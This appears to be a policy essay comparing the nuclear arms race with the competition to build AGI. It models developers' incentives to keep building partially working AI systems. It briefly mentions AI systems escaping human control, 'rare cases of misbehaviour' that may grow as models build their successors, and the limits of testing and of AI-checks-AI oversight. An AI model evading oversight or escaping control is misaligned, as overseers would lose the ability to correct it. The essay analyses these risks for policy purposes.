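# Racing dynamics in AGI development and the incentives created by partially working systems

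## Nuclear deterrence, arms control and the competition to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in almost every field. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build AGI, and some aim to go on to build superintelligence. Both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power.

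Experts do not agree on exactly where AGI begins. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (eds. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor define the term. Most settled on a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Under that definition, two governments could still disagree about whether a rival already has AGI.

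Writers often compare the competition to build AGI with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and most proposals for managing it borrow from Cold War thinking. The comparison fits less well for unfinished systems, because a half-built bomb is of little use, whereas an AI system that falls short of AGI can already earn money, serve an army and speed up further research.

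### How nuclear deterrence works

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat works only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) said that the United States had to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society, and that a rival had to believe it could and would do so.

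McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground in the United States force, 656 more on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any moment, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he reckoned that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet attack that eliminated four out of every five alert weapons would therefore still have left about 440, before any losses to Soviet defences. McNamara used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to wipe out the other side's retaliatory forces, which is much more than the ability to shoot first. He judged that the Soviet Union did not have this capability and could not get it.

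Under mutual assured destruction, each side has a second-strike capability, meaning it can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. This makes a first strike irrational, because even a very successful one leaves enough enemy missiles to ruin the attacker. Each side can work out that the other has this reason not to strike first, and so has less reason to fire at the first ambiguous warning. Vulnerable weapons create pressure to strike first. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that a state whose missiles and bombers are easy to destroy on the ground has to use them before an attack arrives.

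Jervis also thought that secure retaliatory forces made arms racing much less useful militarily. A state can protect its second-strike capability for far less than its rival spends trying to threaten it, so it need not match every increase its rival makes. He estimated that in the 1970s the United States spent less than one per cent of national output on deterring a direct attack.

Missile defence can unsettle this balance, even though it looks peaceful. A shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. A state with both a shield and accurate missiles therefore moves closer to a first-strike capability, which gives its rival reason to respond. In late 1966 the armed forces wanted to deploy a missile defence system called Nike-X. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara advised against using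 it to protect American cities from a heavy Soviet attack. He argued that the Soviet Union would respond by adding offensive missiles, leaving the United States with the same risk of attack and much the same damage if one came. He did see some value in a limited system, costing about $4 billion, to defend against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

McNamara publicly called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Five years later the two governments signed a treaty based on the same reasoning.

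### The security dilemma

The dispute over missile defence is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond. This can happen even when no state has aggressive plans. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid Germany's coasts, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet too, the British saw it as directed against them. Jervis thought they were partly right but overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

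The dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking. It nearly disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state that buys only fortifications shows its neighbours that it is not planning to invade. But many weapons are hard to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. AI is also hard to classify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that its civilian and military applications are often functionally identical.

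### Two games: the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps distinguish two situations that look alike to an outside observer. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for a new technology or hold back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The payoffs below run from 3 for the best outcome to 0 for the worst, with A's payoff listed first.

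| Prisoner's Dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A by one point in both cases. B reasons in the same way, so both states race and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by holding back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each hunter prefers to cooperate if the others will, and to defect if not.

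| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here mutual restraint is everyone's first choice, and a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. If we treat the payoffs as amounts and let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back, then holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A does better to hold back only if p is greater than one half. If falling behind an armed rival would be a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0, then holding back is worth 3p − 4(1 − p), and A needs to be more than five-sixths sure of B. Two states that both want restraint can easily fail to reach that level of confidence.

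Jervis considered the fear of holding back while the other side arms to be the strongest force behind the security dilemma. This fear shaped the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two camps disagreed about how bad that outcome would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a safety margin to live with a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first.

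Planners sometimes leave out a cell of the table. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after comparing what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

In both games, states are more likely to cooperate when mutual restraint brings larger gains or when a state loses less if its rival cheats. Defecting is the only rational move in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but restraint becomes possible when players expect to meet again indefinitely, because they can punish cheating later. Repetition would help little in a race whose winner could prevent further rounds. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate descriptions of international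 conflict, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements with no authority above them.

### Three attempts at nuclear arms control

The first and most ambitious attempt at nuclear arms control came in March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. A group of American officials and advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes an authority that would own all uranium and thorium mines, oversee research and production plants, inspect for secret weapons work and license peaceful uses. The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added penalties that no Security Council member could veto, and the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place.

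Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with the weapons prohibited first and enforcement settled afterwards. Neither side changed its position over the following six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and both countries continued their bomb programmes. Each had in effect asked the other to hold back first and trust it to follow. The Americans feared that the Soviets would build a bomb in secret, which they were already doing with the help of espionage. The Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

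The idea had supporters, and *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a review of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But even a signed agreement would have run into trouble, because the plan relied on uranium being rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for control of the mines to work.

Diplomats set a more modest goal with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. The remaining members renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and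 a promise from the five to work towards disarmament. In 1995 the members agreed to keep the treaty in force indefinitely. A summary of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) (2011)* gives the number of parties as 188.

So restraint can spread widely when the states that accept it get something they want. The NPT also shows the risk of such a bargain, since useful technology does not always stay peaceful. Summerscales names India and Pakistan among the countries that first received civilian nuclear help and later built weapons. NPT members also still disagree over the terms. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that their May 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament,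 non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The United States and the Soviet Union took a different approach in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced two agreements in May 1972. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, wrote McNamara's worry about missile defences into law by limiting each country to two defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece, later reduced to one site. That was far too few to stop a retaliatory attack. According to an official commentary on the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side deliberately left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

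The companion Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists unequal caps of 1,054 land-based silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides could still expand them. The United States was already fitting several warheads to a single missile.

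Each side used reconnaissance satellites to check the other's compliance, so no inspectors were needed on foreign soil. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that "national technical means" was the agreements' euphemism for these satellites. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its weapons from them. This method suited missile silos, which are large, fixed and slow to build. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, ending it.

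### Who is competing at the end of 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races. One is among about five companies, though Ferguson allows that there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen. The other is between the American and Chinese governments.

The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and the AI division of SpaceX are also developing advanced systems. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are some months behind, but they make the best models that anyone can download and run. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so public rankings only partly show who is ahead. How much advantage a lead of some months gives is still disputed.

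The US government has mostly chosen not to restrain its AI companies. Ferguson reports that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to stop states from passing laws that would obstruct a national strategy of "global AI dominance", and not to create a new federal AI regulator. An executive order in June asked some developers to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. President Trump had postponed an earlier version, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries, although they have since held talks on AI.

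Private companies had no comparable role in the early nuclear race. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, contrasts today's developers with the Manhattan Project scientists, who worked in state-imposed isolation. It also casts doubt on whether governments will know when a rival has reached superintelligence. AI systems leave no airborne trace like the radioactive debris that American and British aircraft collected on paper filters within days or weeks of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Even with that evidence, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

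## What a partly working AI system gives its developer

A partially working system is an AI system short of AGI that is already useful, though unreliable or not known to be safe. It starts to benefit its developer as soon as people can use it. By contrast, the Soviet Union had spent four years on a crash programme to build an atomic bomb by the summer of 1949 and still had no weapon. The developer's gain from a partially working system is an intermediate payoff, and the developer keeps it whether or not anyone ever reaches AGI.

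### Two payoff curves

Suppose a bomb programme has five stages that cost 1 unit each. The first four stages bring in nothing, and a working bomb is worth 10. A government would have to spend 5 units for a chance at 10, so it should start only if it thinks success is more likely than failure. Now suppose an AI programme also has five stages at 1 unit each, but every stage produces a system that earns 2. Each stage pays for itself, so the developer can keep going even if it thinks AGI is impossible.

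A government that halts its bomb programme after the fourth stage gives up the hope of a bomb but no income, while an AI developer that halts gives up the earnings from its next system, which it may have been counting on to pay for the one after that. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical model of the transition to AGI, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) say that the exact point at which machines match people is economically moot. They expected AI to transform the economy within one to two years, wherever that point lay.

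A bomb designer can also estimate the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, but nobody can calculate how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, or say whether there is a single threshold.

Nuclear programmes did bring benefits before they produced bombs, though. From 1960 India ran a research reactor supplied by Canada, and it used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. In 1994, twelve years before its first nuclear test, North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for a US promise of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

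These cases weaken the contrast, but most of it remains. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bombs generally use about 90 per cent. Electricity customers pay nothing for the extra enrichment, so a state that goes far beyond what its reactors need arouses suspicion. AI has no obvious gap of this kind, because improving a system's ability to plan, write code and find errors raises both what customers will pay and the damage the system could do. North Korea was also rewarded for agreeing to stop, whereas AI developers are rewarded for continuing.

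The AI curve is not perfectly smooth either. A large training run earns nothing until it finishes, and the resulting system may disappoint. But the wait is short, with an average of four months between new models, according to Goldstein (2026) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Revenue and investment

Investors pay for expected profits as well as present ones, so a partially working system attracts money partly because it suggests what its developer might build next. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, even as the company warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were aiming for potentially record-breaking share offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of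 IPOs* (2026). The money helps pay for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A long pause in development would give investors a reason to lower their estimates of future profits.

A developer may still earn this income after finding evidence that its system is dangerous, if it can restrict the riskiest capabilities and sell the rest. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

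A developer that keeps selling the same model makes less profit over time. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push prices down towards the cost of compute for any measurable work that AI can do. A developer whose rivals have caught up with last year's model needs a better one to keep its margins.

Demand also does not depend on reaching AGI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on AI's part in the company's own research, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark considered what would happen if progress stalled. They still expected major changes, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. The forecast comes from a firm that sells AI, but such firms also use forecasts like this to decide whether to build the next model.

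### Military and cyber value

An AI system that can find flaws in a customer's software can also find them in an enemy's. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from general release because it could do this. In the first weeks of a defensive project named Glasswing, the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than defenders could patch them.

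Goldstein calls Mythos Preview the most powerful cyber weapon in history, but that is hard to establish from a count of flaws. His other examples are better evidence of what governments want, and they show that the US government wanted to use unfinished AI systems and keep them from others. He cites a report that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to work on offensive cyber operations. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

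Cryptography gives the clearest case. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that take too long to solve without the key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

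On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer official standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had expected to move their own systems to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

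According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the government had known for months that AI companies were making much faster progress than expected, because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration then asked them to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* that the agency disputed the reports of a requested pause.

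Whatever the NSA asked for, the case shows how one dangerous result can be a reason both to stop research and to continue it. One reason to pause is that nobody can steal research that has not been done. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so another company, including one in China, could probably do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI made this argument, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, but their statement did not announce a pause.

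Timing is another reason to continue. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI was getting good at breaking codes at almost the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its older algorithms. A weakness found now can still change what replaces them. Green added the condition that AI not undermine all the hard mathematical problems at once, and HAWK had itself been a candidate replacement.

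### Faster AI research

An AI system that writes code can help build its successor. Recursive self-improvement would mean AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors without people. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but they gave figures for how much its model, Claude, already contributed.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | 2026 | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
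| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times that level in the second quarter | Almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
| Researchers' estimate of their output with AI | – | 4 times their output without it (median of 130 staff, March) | Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
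| Speed-up Claude achieved in code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025 | About 52-fold in April | Depends on how much room the starting code leaves |
| How often Claude chose a better next research step than a person | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April | Covers only moments when the person had taken a detour |

The 52-fold figure measures one exercise with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same piece of training code and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real training speed-up, and Goldstein misread it as meaning that Claude could run its own code 52 times faster. The last row also needs care, because on a separate set of moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude's suggestion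 was better only about 20 per cent of the time.

Faster coding speeds up a whole project by less than it speeds up the coding, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 80 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, while the other 20 per cent does not change. The project now needs 10 + 20 = 30 per cent of the original time, so it runs about 3.3 times faster. Even instant coding could not make it more than five times faster. Anthropic had already run into this problem, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it.

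Two outsiders quoted in Scientific American were unimpressed. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train", and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, saw steady progress and no cause for alarm. A developer could gain on its rivals even if they are right that full self-improvement is not close, and a much smaller speed-up than the ones in the table would be worth paying for. In November METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, also found that progress there had accelerated.

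### Information about capabilities and risks

A developer also learns what a system can do by building it. OpenAI tested Astra and found that it had crossed its cyber threshold, and testing also revealed the cryptographic weaknesses. A company can use these results to decide where to invest next and what to guard. At first, only the company knows the results. The government learned about the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them, months before the public found out.

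Some of this information leaks even when the company keeps its methods secret. Once one developer has shown that something can be done, its rivals know the effort is not hopeless. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore withheld the exact timelines of their discoveries as well as their techniques.

Even a developer frightened by the risks of AI may keep building in order to learn about them. If it stops, it can no longer examine the most advanced systems at first hand, while its competitors go on making them. It may reasonably conclude that it can do more for safety by staying at the frontier. But every developer can reach the same conclusion, including those whose safety work is poor.

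### Gold from a dangerous machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. After a podcast interview in 2023, a listener asked him whether fear of AI was just the latest doomsday scare, as fear of nuclear weapons had been. He replied that nobody makes money by starting a nuclear war, and everyone knows what would follow. He then asked the audience to imagine nuclear weapons made from a billion pounds of laundry detergent, which produce gold until somebody builds one that is too large, igniting the atmosphere and killing everyone. In this scenario, nobody can calculate "exactly how large is too large", and the private laboratories making the gold do not want to hear that they could ignite the atmosphere.

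Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere by heating the air enough to start self-sustaining nuclear fusion. They worked through the physics and concluded that it would not. AI developers have no theory that would let them do the same for their systems. Yudkowsky's comparison shows why people might keep building AI even if it were dangerous, but it cannot show that AI is dangerous, because Yudkowsky assumes that a fatal size exists, which his critics dispute.

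Suppose each new system earns its developer 1 unit and carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent over ten systems (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and just over 50 per cent over 35. But the developer decides on one system at a time. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 40 units, the expected loss from the next system is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 units. That is less than the 1 unit it stands to gain, so it has an incentive to continue.

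A society that counts the same catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 faces an expected loss of 20 and would stop. The developer and society can agree on the odds and still choose differently, because a company can lose no more than it has, while most of the harm would fall on people who own no part of it. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar gap in their model, in which firms profit from AI agents that nobody has properly checked and leave the wider economy to bear the risk. Society may also gain more than the developer from each step, for instance through new medicines, and it would want to continue too if its gain were above 20 units.

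The constant 2 per cent risk is assumed for convenience, and changing that assumption changes what a developer should infer from a good safety record. Suppose instead that exactly one of the next 50 steps is fatal, with each equally likely to be the one. The first step again carries a 2 per cent risk. After ten safe steps, 40 remain, so the risk of the next is 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. After 30 safe steps it is 5 per cent. A developer that counts the loss at 40 would break even on the eleventh step and stop before the twelfth, but it would carry on if it took the ten safe steps as proof that the technology was harmless.

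### Adding a rival

The same calculation can include competition if a developer's utility is *a* − *mb*, where *a* is its own capability, *b* is its rival's, and *m* is how much it minds the rival's strength. Companies in a growing market may have a small *m* because both can prosper, while a government that fears domination has a large one.

If *m* = 2 and two developers each add one unit of capability, each ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. Both would have been better off adding nothing, which would have left them at 0. Yet each adds its unit, because doing so is worth 1 to it whatever the other does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever *m* is greater than 1. If *m* is less than 1, both gain from the competition as long as nothing goes wrong.

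So far, the rival has made the outcome worse without changing what a developer gains from its own next step. That gain increases if pausing would help the rival. If, for example, the customers, staff and investors who leave a paused developer raise its rival's capability by half a unit, a pause leaves the developer worse off by its own unit plus 2 × 0.5, or 2 units in all. At a 2 per cent risk, it would stop only if it counted the catastrophe as a loss of more than 100 units, compared with 50 for a developer without rivals.

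The developer may also doubt that stopping would make anyone much safer, since its rival would keep taking a 2 per cent risk each round. If both continue, the chance of catastrophe per round rises to nearly 4 per cent. Favaro and Clark raised a related worry that in a coordinated pause, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

### How a system that usually works hides its faults

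These calculations assume that the developer knows the risk. In practice it has to estimate the risk from how its systems behave, and they mostly behave well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much a good average can leave out. They tested 18 models on 544 questions they had written to be easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

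The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to about 86 per cent. The gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do every time ranged from about 8 percentage points for the best of the 18 models to 80 for the worst.

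Someone who tries a system a few times will mostly see it succeed. If a fault appears at random in 3 per cent of uses, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 54 per cent chance of never seeing it. A tester who makes 100 attempts will miss a one-in-a-thousand fault about nine times out of ten. If the system were used a million times a day, that fault would appear about a thousand times a day.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how hard it is to judge reliability from a run of successes, although it does not test dangerous behaviour. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and mistakes such as miscounting mugs are harmless. The same difficulty affects the evidence for AI progress. Favaro and Clark wrote of tasks that models can "reliably complete", and said that in early 2026 Claude could do software tasks that take a person 12 hours. They explain in a footnote that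 the main measure requires success only half the time, although the trend looks the same at 80 per cent.

People can check some results easily. If an AI system produces an attack on a signature scheme, anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Catalini and colleagues observe that people could check the output of the first popular AI products, such as chat and short pieces of code, in seconds. Longer tasks take longer to check, but competitors still push each other to deploy. Using one AI system to check another helps only partly, because both may miss the same errors. Anthropic's automated reviewer, run over past changes to the company's code, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

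### Warnings and help with safety

Gradual progress gives people time to react, which a sudden jump would not. If a secret project had gone straight from nothing to a system that could break the internet's encryption, defenders would have had no notice. Instead, reports from the companies prompted the NSA to warn the public sooner than even they had expected. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had already signed in August, warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. None of them could have been so specific without having seen what unfinished systems could do.

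Partially working systems can also do safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers took the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it each attempt closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Even so, a complete halt in 2024 would have ruled out work of this kind.

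How reassuring this is depends on whether the worst dangers appear first in milder forms. The danger from AI that finds software flaws does, because systems can find small flaws before they can find large ones. There is no such warning with Yudkowsky's gold-making bombs, because every one works perfectly until the last. Loss of control could follow either pattern. Favaro and Clark thought that today's rare cases of misbehaviour might become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

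Warnings also affect the developer and the rest of society differently. Suppose warnings let people prevent half of all catastrophes, cutting the risk of each step from 2 per cent to 1. The developer that counts the loss at 40 now expects to lose 0.4 and has more reason to continue. The society that counts it at 1,000 still expects to lose 10 for a gain of 1. It would break even only if warnings prevented 19 of every 20 catastrophes.

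## The case for racing to stay ahead

A government can accept that a race to AGI is dangerous and still conclude that it should race. The argument rests on the claims that AGI is feasible within a few years, that whoever has it first will gain great power over everyone else, and that rivals will keep building even if one country stops. If so, a country that holds back alone hands that power to a rival and leaves the world facing the same danger.

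Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made this argument famous in June 2024 with his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, which lays out the geopolitical case in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Lawfare noted at the time that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. President Trump made the same point in September 2026, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

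Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, made a more cautious version of this case in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wants to slow China's AI development and use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

### How soon AGI could arrive

Amodei's evidence is that, for over a decade, AI systems have become predictably better as developers trained them with more compute and on more tasks. He is concerned with what he calls powerful AI, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. In January he thought it could be one to two years away and would very probably arrive within the next few years.

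Some people who oppose an unrestrained race also expect AI to advance quickly. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Amodei admits that a trend can stop, and Sarah Kreps, in her chapter in the same collection, estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. The date matters because if AGI were 20 years away, a lead of several months today could change hands many times before it made a difference.

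### What the winner would gain

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, and a two-year lead would create a gap like the one Iraq faced.

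This assumes that armies could field new weapons about as fast as AI invented them, although factories and testing take time. Aschenbrenner allowed for such delays but expected robots to do much of the building.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not give anyone a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. The attack would be extremely complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys. Amodei answers that powerful AI might find submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a country might also fall to propaganda and surveillance, with no clear moment to threaten retaliation. He is not sure that any of this is possible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. People also disagree about whether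 such an advantage would last.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both care a great deal about which country wins. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Robot police and soldiers might never refuse, so Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could become permanent. Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat of this kind, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies. He wants democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home, so on his account a democracy winning is not enough. Winning also helps only if the winner can control the AI it has built, which many opponents of racing doubt.

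### Whether rivals would stop

Amodei wrote that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian states "would simply keep going". He thought the technology was too valuable for them to give up and saw no way to enforce a promise to stop.

Aschenbrenner made a similar point by comparing AI agreements with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building more. A country that cheated on an AI agreement might gain a lead of a few months and win outright. He therefore expected any such agreement to collapse while the race was close.

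He also thought China could catch up. In a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and American companies guarded their work so badly that China could steal their methods or even a finished model.

But the Chinese effort he feared had not yet begun when he wrote in 2024. He described what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership "wakes up to AGI", and an American race could help cause that. Each government could then take the other's response as proof that it had been right to race. Amodei has doubts about cooperation, but he thinks states might agree to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. The same reasoning would apply to losing control of AI if Chinese leaders feared that as much.

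Chinese developers also depend partly on American ones because they use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against distillation had slowed Chinese companies. Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month partly for this reason, according to a person familiar with the matter. If American companies stopped advancing, their Chinese rivals would eventually run out of stronger models to learn from. They would probably keep developing AI, but their reliance on distillation weakens Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast.

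### What holding back would do to the risk

A developer that pauses while its rival continues still removes some of the danger, because it stops adding its own risk to its rival's.

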